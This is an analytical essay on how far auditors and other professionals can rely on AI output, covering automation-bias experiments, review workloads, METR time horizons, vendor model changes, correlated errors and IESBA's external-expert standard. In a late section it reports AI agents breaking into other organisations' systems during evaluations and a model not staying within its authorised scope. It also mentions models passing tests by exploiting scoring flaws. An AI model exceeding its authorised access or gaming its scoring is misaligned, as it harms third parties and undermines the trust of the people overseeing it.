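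The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The training did not prevent the damage but may have reduced it, which the trial could not test because it had no untrained group.

Other results are milder. In an experiment on reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI's feedback was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would improve accuracy overall if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold is about 42%. These thresholds assume that people respond to the feedback in the same way however accurate the AI is, which is doubtful.

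*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial run by the model's developers, gives the most reassuring figures. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 of those met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting its error. Pathologists could still have accepted the model's errors well over 10% of the time, because the definition excludes cases where a pathologist accepted a wrong prediction on a slide she would have misread anyway.

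A professional can judge a case correctly and still act on an AI system's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes trainee radiologists who saw misleading risk estimates for breast scans. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate. Similarly, a lease manager might read the renewal clause correctly and then accept the system's figure for the debt, even though that figure doesn't account for the clause.

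Professionals also rely on AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen, even though both came partly from the same image. The manager would make that second mistake if she and the system both read a contract without its amendment and she took their agreement as confirmation.

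### The same error under two labels

None of these experiments shows whether the same professionals would have been better at catching a colleague's mistakes. Researchers can test this by showing people the same error and varying only whether they are told that an AI or a person made it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes the most direct test, in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers each reviewed a student's work with a deliberately inaccurate score. The researchers attributed the score at random to a person or an AI system, then measured how unfair it remained after the teacher revised it. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that teachers were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought AI had given it. The teachers had the student's work in front of them, so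 they lacked the reason to defer to AI that someone unable to see the work might have.

Doctors have shown less difference in how well they catch AI and human errors. In *Do as AI say* (2021), 265 physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system or from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong for two of the X-rays, and wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried, even though radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from AI. In a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was right, and physicians were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from AI.

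In the experiment closest to the manager's situation, 1,261 managers and executives had twenty minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. The documents concerned finance or human resources, according to AEA RCT Registry's *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. One group was told that an unnamed AI tool had produced them, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. The consultancy BCG, whose researchers helped run the study, says in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. But SUCCESS, a business magazine, reports that differences across the full sample were small. Managers monitored the AI teammate's work noticeably less closely than the tool's only if their companies already treated AI as an employee. The researchers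 counted only 813 of the responses as reliable, and discarding a third of a randomised sample can make the remaining groups less comparable.

These results suggest that wrong suggestions mislead people whether they are labelled as human or AI, and that the AI label sometimes makes this somewhat worse. We can't tell from them whether AI errors are harder to catch, because juniors and AI systems make different mistakes, and these experiments used identical errors under both labels. A firm could compare their real mistakes by having juniors and the system read the same 300 leases, carefully establishing the correct entries, and giving managers the juniors' and the system's entries to review without saying which were which.

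### Why the system's own errors may be harder to see

AI drafts show fewer signs of doubt than a junior's work, as Rafael Patron observed of legal research. *Augmentation or erosion?* says this plausibly increases automation bias, but that the studies it reviewed did not test the effect directly.

Reviewers also look for the mistakes they expect. The manager knows from experience that juniors make mistakes on leases with several amendments, so she reads those carefully and skims the simple ones. If the system handles the amendments well but misreads a few simple leases because of a scanning fault, she will check the wrong leases closely.

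An accurate system's errors are harder to catch, because people miss more of what they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. In most of the experiments with professionals, between a quarter and a half of the advice was wrong. A good lease system might be wrong once in a hundred entries, so the manager would face fewer errors but could miss a larger share of them than radiologists or physicians did in the laboratory.

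The last difference is the volume of work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. As the use of AI grew, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, both on code written by people and on code written by AI. Changes that involved AI were also less likely to get a formal human review, typically by about eight percentage points. That gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each person had contributed, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific programmers rather than a general leniency towards AI.

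### A firm that doubled its output

The best record of how volume affects review comes from a software company that set out to double its programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in.

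| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the code | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025. The researchers credit AI with a smaller increase, of about 1.46 times, after accounting for the other changes at the company. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. On these figures, about nine times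 as many pull requests as before received no human review.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change nevertheless fell slightly. If reviewers had been letting through many changes that immediately broke the product, programmers would have had to undo more of them, so the figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It may also be that the reviews the company gave up had not been catching much.

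Flat revert rates cannot show that the code is as good as before. Programmers won't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and a security hole may go unnoticed for years. They also often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and the number of bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, faster than pull requests as a whole. He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they had no data on which files the fixes touched. The number of faults can also grow while the revert rate stays steady, since doubling the output at the same rate doubles the number of reverted changes.

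In the lease review, the equivalent of a revert is a correction to accounts the manager has already signed. Few corrections would be weak evidence that the system had found the renewal options, since a missed option may never be discovered.

The company is also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code. A programmer can undo a bad change within minutes, more easily than an auditor can undo a signed opinion.

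### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A manager who reads few leases herself may become worse at reading them. The best-known recent evidence that people can lose skills this way comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It compared examinations that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their hospitals introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

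Critics objected that the study was observational. The patients in the two periods were different people, and doctors presumably helped choose which examinations to do without AI. The hospitals were also performing more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. These are good reasons not to attribute the whole six-point drop to lost skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test all of them without it.

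A decline, even if real, would affect the manager's ability to find something unaided, which only partly overlaps with her ability to review. She could become slower at reading a whole lease and still recognise a bad entry when someone showed her the clause. The overlap is greatest for the "no option" entries, which she can check only by searching the lease herself, so losing the skill would do the most harm there. A firm could guard against this by having each manager read a few dozen leases a year without the system and keeping a record of her results.

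### Changes to review, and what they cost

In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, methods that made people think before accepting the AI's answer generally helped, while showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. The simplest such method is to have the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the system's. This adds almost no work for a "no option" entry, because the manager has to search the whole lease anyway. But for an entry that cites a clause, she has to spend ten minutes on the lease instead of one on the clause, which removes most of the system's benefit.

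It is also uncertain how much it matters whether reviewers see the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial in which Everett and colleagues tested both orders with physicians. Both led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, but physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

Warnings from other models can direct a reviewer's attention while taking less of her time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. The model's recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage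 points higher than the others, but they saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The firm would have to pay for three more models on every lease, and a green light would make matters worse whenever all three shared the system's mistake.

Writing a memo that tells reviewers how a tool was built takes even less effort, perhaps an afternoon. In one experiment, a data test that did not use AI warned auditors of possible fraud. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that, among auditors who had inherited the test from someone else, 34% of those with a memo describing its development decided to look into the warning. That was a substantially larger share than among those with little explanation, but a smaller share than among auditors who had developed the test themselves. About two-thirds of the auditors with the memo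 still did not follow up.

Feedback alone may do little to help reviewers catch AI errors. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI system wrongly sorted fictitious patients by whether they were highly sensitive to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients and saw who recovered. In one experiment the treatment did nothing, and the doctors did not notice. They were apparently no better at spotting the system's error than lay people had been in an earlier study. A manager who hears about an occasional correction months after signing has far less to learn from than these doctors did.

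Reading a sample carefully takes less time than skimming everything, but it leaves the other entries unread. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which work can go through without human review, rather than discovering later that reviewers had stopped reading. Sampling works better if somebody collects the results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish the person who corrects single outputs from those who watch a system's behaviour over many tasks and can have it changed. A manager who finds a misread clause corrects one entry, while a colleague who sees the same misreading in twelve audits can take the system out of use. The firm has to pay for that colleague, and managers have to report errors even when it would be quicker just to fix them.

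Planting errors measures how well the manager reviews. Suppose a colleague alters 50 of the 1,000 entries before the manager checks them all, and she finds 30 of the altered ones. Her detection rate is about 60%, with a 95% margin of roughly 14 points either way. If she also finds 12 real errors, there were probably about 12 / 0.6 = 20, so about eight remain in the accounts. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are harder to find, more than eight remain.

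Planting errors also makes them less rare, which may keep the manager alert. Airport security adds fictional weapons to X-ray images partly for this reason. Devising 50 plausible errors would cost $1,000, at ten minutes each and $120 an hour. Somebody must also keep a reliable list of the planted errors and restore the original entries before the manager signs, or the firm will have added errors to the accounts.

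## Whether a good record predicts the next case

The lease manager reads only thirty of the junior's entries partly because he did last year's leases well. She assumes that he will be about as careful this year, that someone who can follow an amended contract can follow a simple one, and that he is still the person she worked with. She also expects that if he has a bad week, it will affect only the files he is working on. She may have less reason to assume these things about an AI system, even if its record is excellent.

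### Success half the time and success most of the time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is probably the best-known record of how much work AI systems can do without help. METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to measure how hard each task is. It has a model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take rather than how long the model takes, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

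In the form that METR (2026) uses, the chance of success is

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. For the chance to be 80%, *β* × (log *h* − log *t*) must equal log 4, so the 80% horizon is *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

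On version 1.1 of the test, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the task about tenfold, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about twenty seconds. That extrapolation deserves little weight. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, although the manager needs a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%. METR does not publish one because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

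In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and its 50% horizon was probably at least 16 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

Shorter horizons are uncertain too. When METR (2026) moved to version 1.1 in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, mainly because the tasks had changed, so figures from different versions are not comparable. Only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more had measured human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of improvement hardly changed.

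The manager also can't infer much from a 16-hour horizon about five weeks of lease reading. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, her review is a ten-minute task done 1,000 times, so she needs the error rate for ten-minute tasks. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 7%, but it is not based on lease reading, and it may be a poor guide for tasks that short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them thirty.

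### Running the same task again

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a system fails at random or always on the same tasks. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Running a system twice cannot expose an error that it makes on every run. Suppose that, in a set of difficult leases, a system always gets a third right, always gets a third wrong, and varies on the rest, where it is right half the time. Two runs will agree on the right answer for 5/12 of the leases (the third it always gets right, plus a quarter of the third on which it varies), agree on the wrong answer for another 5/12, and disagree on the remaining sixth. When the two runs agree, the system is therefore right half the time, the same as for a single run. Repetition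 would help more on easier leases, where the system rarely gets the same lease wrong on every run.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, February 2026) proposed twelve measures of reliability that are separate from average success. They concern whether an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools) behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with small changes in its instructions or surroundings, fails in predictable places, and avoids the worst kinds of failure. Across 14 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Later models may do better, but this finding is a reason not to infer greater reliability from a higher average score.

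People are also inconsistent, but the manager has some idea of when the junior will be, and the junior will not usually read a contract differently because the manager rephrased the request.

### Hard tasks and easier ones

Professional examinations work as credentials because people who can do hard tasks can usually do easier ones. An AI system's success at hard tasks is a much weaker guide to its success at easier ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. These time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and reasoning. A model that could manage a two-hour programming task might have failed at three minutes of clicking through a website. Both kinds of horizon were growing at similar rates, so the absolute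 figures are out of date, but the ratio between them would stay about the same if those rates continued.

OpenAI's records of its own research show the same unevenness within one job. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A human engineer trusted to monitor training could usually launch it too.

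The agents' overall success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using company data of this kind, that METR's time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. This is a little unfair to METR, which warns that its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and can be marked automatically, and that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Naam's criticism still applies to anyone who relies on a benchmark to judge whether an AI can do a job.

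The gap seems widest where the work calls for judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported results on a wider range of tasks relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on an account in MIT Technology Review, says models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

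Two case studies from July 2026 come closer to ordinary delegation. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

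Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer. But they were also best placed to see what was wrong. A supervisor who watched a doctoral student build and run every experiment unaided would expect a result at least worth discussing, because students usually develop skill and judgment together. The agents had the skill but not enough judgment. An audit manager could make the same mistake by trusting a system's opinion on which shops the company will keep because it read 1,000 contracts overnight.

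### When the vendor changes the model

The vendor replaces the model inside the lease system after a year of good results. The firm's records describe only the old model, so relying on them now is like judging a new employee by a predecessor's references. The new model may well be better on average, but it can still be worse at something the old one did reliably.

An AI system's performance can change substantially while its product name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-3.5 got better at the same task over the same months. These were early models, and the task was artificial.

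Results can also change when the model does not. When METR ran GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models, in new testing software, they scored significantly lower than in the old software. So the firm needs to hear about changes to the program around the model, such as its standing instructions or the search tool that selects passages from a contract. Even an unchanged system can become wrong when circumstances change. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a legal tool that becomes outdated when a court overrules a case. The manager's system could become outdated in the same way if a client adopts a new standard lease.

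Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that if a person and an AI system have done better together than either did alone, that history helps to justify accepting what they produce next. But the history is evidence only about one way of working on one task with one system, and they note that researchers know little about how well such results hold after the system is updated. On their account, the reviewer's habits are also part of the record, so a manager who has stopped opening the contracts is no longer following the process that produced the good results.

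The firm could require the vendor to print the version on every batch of entries, give notice before changing the model or the software around it, and keep the old version available for a month. It would keep its own test set of leases with agreed answers, hidden from the vendor so that the product can't be tuned to pass, and rerun the test after each notice. A smaller monthly run would guard against unannounced changes. The firm could also run both versions on the current year's leases and review only those on which they differ. Reviewing 24 leases at ten minutes each would take four hours. This comparison would cover contracts unlike any in the test set, but it would not reveal errors common to both versions.

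Testing takes time and money. METR typically needs one to two weeks to test a model, partly because people have to review runs that the model may have passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and it has left some major models untested. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, a firm that needs two months to collect enough cases has a valid record for about one month in three. The firm might do better to buy a product that changes less often, even if its model is slightly worse.

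### One fault and a hundred clients

Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients, and each has a 1% chance of a serious error in its lease figures this year. If a different junior reads the leases for each client, the errors are roughly independent. If one AI system reads them all, the 1% may instead be the chance that the system has a fault that affects every client, such as an instruction that makes it skip appendices. Such errors are correlated, meaning they occur together because they share a cause.

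| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of clients affected | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no client is affected | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more are affected | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The expected number of errors is the same, so a firm that looked only at that number would be indifferent. At $10,000 an error, the juniors' errors cost the firm an average of $10,000 a year and almost never as much as $100,000. The system's errors cost nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 million in the other. Real systems probably fall between the two columns, but if half of each client's 1% risk of error comes from a shared fault, the chance of hitting at least ten clients at once is still about 1 in 200.

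The table also bears on how far to believe a clean record. A firm using the juniors would see an error in most years and know roughly where it stood. The firm using the system would probably see none for decades, whether or not the fault was waiting. Shared causes also shrink the evidence in a test. If the firm tests *n* leases, with *m* from each client, and errors within a client have a correlation of *ρ*, the test is worth about

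*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent leases for estimating the error rate. With 900 leases, thirty from each of thirty clients, and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 230. A firm would learn more from three leases at each of 300 clients than from thirty at each of thirty.

Shared faults are at least easier to repair. Once somebody finds out that the system skips appendices, the firm can rerun every lease that has one. Juniors' mistakes more often have separate causes, though juniors can share errors too, as the paralegals with the outdated template did.

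Using a second model to check the first is of limited help because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, their answers would match 33% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

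Suppose the lease system misses 1% of renewal options and so does a second model. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 option in 10,000. If the second model also misses half of the options that the first misses, both miss 50 in 10,000, so the second model catches half of the first's misses instead of 99% of them. The second model is still worth using if it costs little to run, but agreement between the two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two readers whose errors are unrelated.

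A checking model also has its own weak spots. Williams describes a 2026 test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of systems that look for errors planted in the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. The systems were good at spotting cases that do not exist but poor at spotting real cases that a brief had misrepresented, which is where a tired lawyer needs help. A human second reader might complement the lease system better, since Ferrario and colleagues cite evidence that people and AI models often make different kinds of errors.

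### Evidence about outputs

If a record is valid only for one version of a system, one task and one kind of document, professionals need somebody to produce such records. Williams, who works for New York's appellate courts, looked for these records in the state's rules and guidance on legal AI and found that they mostly don't exist. Lawyers must understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and legal aid organisations are told to track error rates, but nobody has published the figures they would need to do so. Instead, the institutions require training, checklists, written policies and human review, which Williams calls substituting process for evidence. In a Mississippi case from June 2026, a lawyer filed invented material even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much checking that tool needed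 on that task.

He proposes that reliance on a tool for each task should be based on how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. Existing studies give only the first of these measurements, for particular tools on particular dates. In one study, commercial legal research products gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. A lawyer can't tell from those rates whether her own product tends to invent cases or overlook them, or whether she would notice the errors.

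Electronic discovery, in which software searches a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit, is Williams's one example of legal technology with good evidence. Courts have accepted it for over a decade. The set of documents is fixed, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so measuring the software's rate shows whether it meets the standard. A memo written by AI has none of these properties. Williams concludes that the usual statistics do not apply to such documents. That seems too strong, because a firm could still count how many of 500 memos contained an invented case. A lawyer could use the count to decide how carefully to check the next memo, but not to determine whether that memo is sound.

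The lease review is closer to electronic discovery than to memo writing, so the manager can use a sample to estimate how many renewal options the system missed. She could read 100 of the 400 leases for which it recorded no option. If two of those had a renewal option, her best estimate would be eight missed options among the 400, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to about 26.

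She could ask the vendor or her own firm's testers for a report like this: "Version 4.2 read 1,200 English retail leases from forty clients in September. It missed 7 of 510 renewal options, all in amendments, and recorded 3 that did not exist. Reviewers caught all 3 invented options but only 2 of the missed ones. A second run changed 11 entries." The vendor could truthfully describe the same result as 99.2% accuracy, but she couldn't tell from that figure that she should read the amendments herself.

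Process still matters, because version records, notice of changes and scheduled retests keep such a statement true. The statement would also be optimistic, since Williams points out that outside testers see only the failures that show up in the output. And it depends on agreed answers, which nobody has for a judgment such as whether a company will renew a lease. A vendor that claims 99% accuracy on that question is reporting how often its system agrees with whoever marked the test.

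## What changes when the system knows more than its supervisor

The person marking an AI system's test may know less about the question than the system does. The lease manager already needs a property lawyer to say whether the tenant is bound to renew the forty leases under foreign law. If an AI system became better at that question than the lawyer, the manager could give it instructions but couldn't tell whether its answers were right. It would then make little sense to compare the system with a supervised junior. The closest human comparison would be an external expert such as the lawyer.

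### The new standard on external experts

IESBA issued a standard on using external experts in January 2025. In its published reasons, IESBA traces the standard partly to the 2022 technology report that contained the technologists' proposal, and also cites the risk that accountants will over-rely on experts they have not properly evaluated. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to *IESBA publishes their Using the Work of an External Expert Standard* by ICAS, the Scottish institute. For audits, it covers periods that begin on or after that date, so auditors of clients that report by calendar year will first apply it to the 2027 accounts.

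The accountant must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the nature and level of the expert's expertise. Capabilities are the expert's ability to use that expertise in the circumstances, which depends largely on time and resources. Objectivity concerns bias, conflicts of interest and undue influence. A leading property lawyer who has one afternoon to review forty leases is competent but not capable, and one who owns a stake in the landlord may not be objective.

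An accountant must not use an expert's work if the expert lacks the necessary competence or capabilities, or if she can't reduce a threat to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level. She also must not use it if she can't determine whether the expert meets these requirements. This is much stricter than the code's rule on the work of others, under which she decides what steps to take, "if any". The board concluded that no safeguard can make up for missing competence or capabilities, but an accountant can sometimes address a threat to objectivity, for example by giving the affected part of the work to another expert.

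IESBA's *Using the Work of an External Expert* (2025), a set of staff answers to common questions, explains that if an expert on an audit refuses to give any of the required information about his interests, the auditor can't use his work, even if confidentiality law prevents him from answering. The expert may start work before the auditor has finished evaluating him, but she may then feel pressure to accept work that is nearly complete. An AI system that finishes overnight would almost always complete the work before the auditor had finished her evaluation.

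### Whether an AI system can be an expert

On a natural reading, an AI system cannot be an expert under this standard. IESBA defines an expert as "an individual possessing expertise" outside the accountant's competence and, where appropriate, that individual's organisation. IESBA's staff add that they expect an individual to be in charge of the work even when an organisation does it. The auditing standards' slightly wider definition, "an individual or organization" (IAASB, 2026), also excludes software.

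A law firm that used AI to analyse the forty leases could still be an external expert if one of its lawyers took charge of the work. If a vendor only sold the manager a subscription, it would not be an external expert, and she would apply the code's factors for technology. Oddly, the same answer about a lease would be subject to a ban if it came through a lawyer she couldn't evaluate, but only to a list of considerations if it came straight from the software. Someone who wants to treat people and AI systems alike would close this gap by applying the three tests to the system too.

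### Competence and capabilities

Some factors for judging competence apply easily to an AI system, such as whether the expert has done similar work before and can explain the inputs, assumptions and methods. Others have no equivalent, such as being a member of a professional body in good standing. The manager would therefore depend heavily on test results, which requires someone who knows the right answers.

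People can still test a system that outperforms one hurried lawyer. Three foreign lawyers with a week for each lease might agree on answers good enough to mark it against. This stops working well once the system is also better than the panel. If the panel is right 97% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the system 99%, and their errors are unrelated, the system will match the panel's answers about 96% of the time and would appear worse than the panel. Later events, such as a court's ruling on a disputed lease, would give a better measure, but they may take years and cover only a few cases.

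For new fields that have no professional bodies yet, the standard lets an accountant consider the expert's experience in a similar field. That helps in judging a human specialist, but an AI system's success in one field is weaker evidence of how it will do in another.

The accountant may also be unable to follow the system's reasoning. The Scottish institute ICAS summarises the technology rules in *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*, which says it is not acceptable to rely on unclear or unexplained outputs. The standard on experts is milder. If an accountant can't understand and explain an expert's findings, that threatens her compliance with the code, but she might address the threat by consulting someone qualified to evaluate the work. The milder rule is more realistic, because an accountant who could fully explain a lawyer's conclusions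 would need the lawyer less.

Capabilities are easier to assess. The system has plenty of time, so the manager would mainly check whether it had complete contracts and the current foreign law. IESBA's staff say that if an expert hires a second expert, the accountant must evaluate both, because the second expert is one of the first expert's resources. Vendors often build products on another company's model, so by analogy the manager should ask about the model as well as the product. The staff also expect that if a firm uses one expert for several audit clients, it will evaluate that expert separately for each client.

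### Objectivity and the presumption of good faith

An AI system owns no shares, but its vendor has commercial interests. For an audit of a listed client, the auditor must ask a human expert for written answers on fifteen matters concerning interests and relationships with the client. The manager could ask a vendor much the same questions. A serious conflict would arise if the client's finance department had used the same product to prepare the lease schedule, because a system that misread an appendix then would probably misread it again during the audit. The standard includes a close parallel, in which the expert's organisation designed or operated the IT system that the expert is examining.

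The vendor also wants the firm to renew its subscription. A product that refers a third of the leases to a lawyer saves less money than one that handles all of them itself, so the vendor has a reason to make its system sound confident. IESBA's staff say that an expert who hopes for more work from a firm does not automatically have a conflict of interest, and it would be unfair to hold a vendor to a stricter standard.

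Objectivity also depends on a presumption of good faith. IESBA's staff say the accountant need not verify what the expert tells her about his interests, though she must investigate if something makes her doubt it. She also usually assumes that a lawyer asked to read leases won't search the client's payroll files. Her reasons are that he understands unstated limits, he could lose his licence, and nearly everyone she has worked with has kept to such limits.

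Events in 2026 make it hard to extend this presumption to AI agents. In August, OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* how its agents had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches of three organisations. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

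The agents that broke into other organisations' systems were taking cybersecurity tests, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a program that only reads leases and fills in a table. It also doesn't show that they meant harm. But an agent can be very good at a task and still exceed its instructions, and a test of accuracy alone would not reveal this. OpenAI tested for this behaviour and delayed a product because of the results.

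The manager should likewise ask for evidence. She could also give the system read-only copies of the leases, keep it out of the client's email and accounts, and have the software log every file the system opens. She would rarely take all these precautions with a lawyer. They reduce the threat from a system that exceeds its instructions, and the standard allows this kind of remedy for threats to objectivity, but they don't make the system's answers more accurate.

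### Replacing one's own view or weighing it

Suppose the system passes all three tests and then disagrees with a reviewer who knows some of the foreign law. Philosophers have long argued about how people should respond to a better judge than themselves. Linda Zagzebski has defended the view that the better judge's opinion should replace one's own reasons. Others treat it as a strong reason to be weighed with the rest of the evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this dispute to AI and favours weighing the system's opinion.

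The main argument for replacement is that if the system has a better track record than the reviewer, she will be right most often by always adopting its answer rather than mixing in her own opinion. Lange sees the appeal, especially for systems that don't get tired. He also suggests that AI works without economic pressure. This is true of the program, but the company that sells it does face that pressure.

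Lange first objects that a user who has often seen the system succeed may assume it has considered a fact that it never received. People also hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, and he thinks AI systems lack such clear signs. Finally, a doctor who discards her own reasons in favour of an unexplained verdict is left with none. If she keeps weighing the evidence, she also has a better chance of keeping her skill.

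Lange proposes that users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems deserve even this conditional deference, though some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

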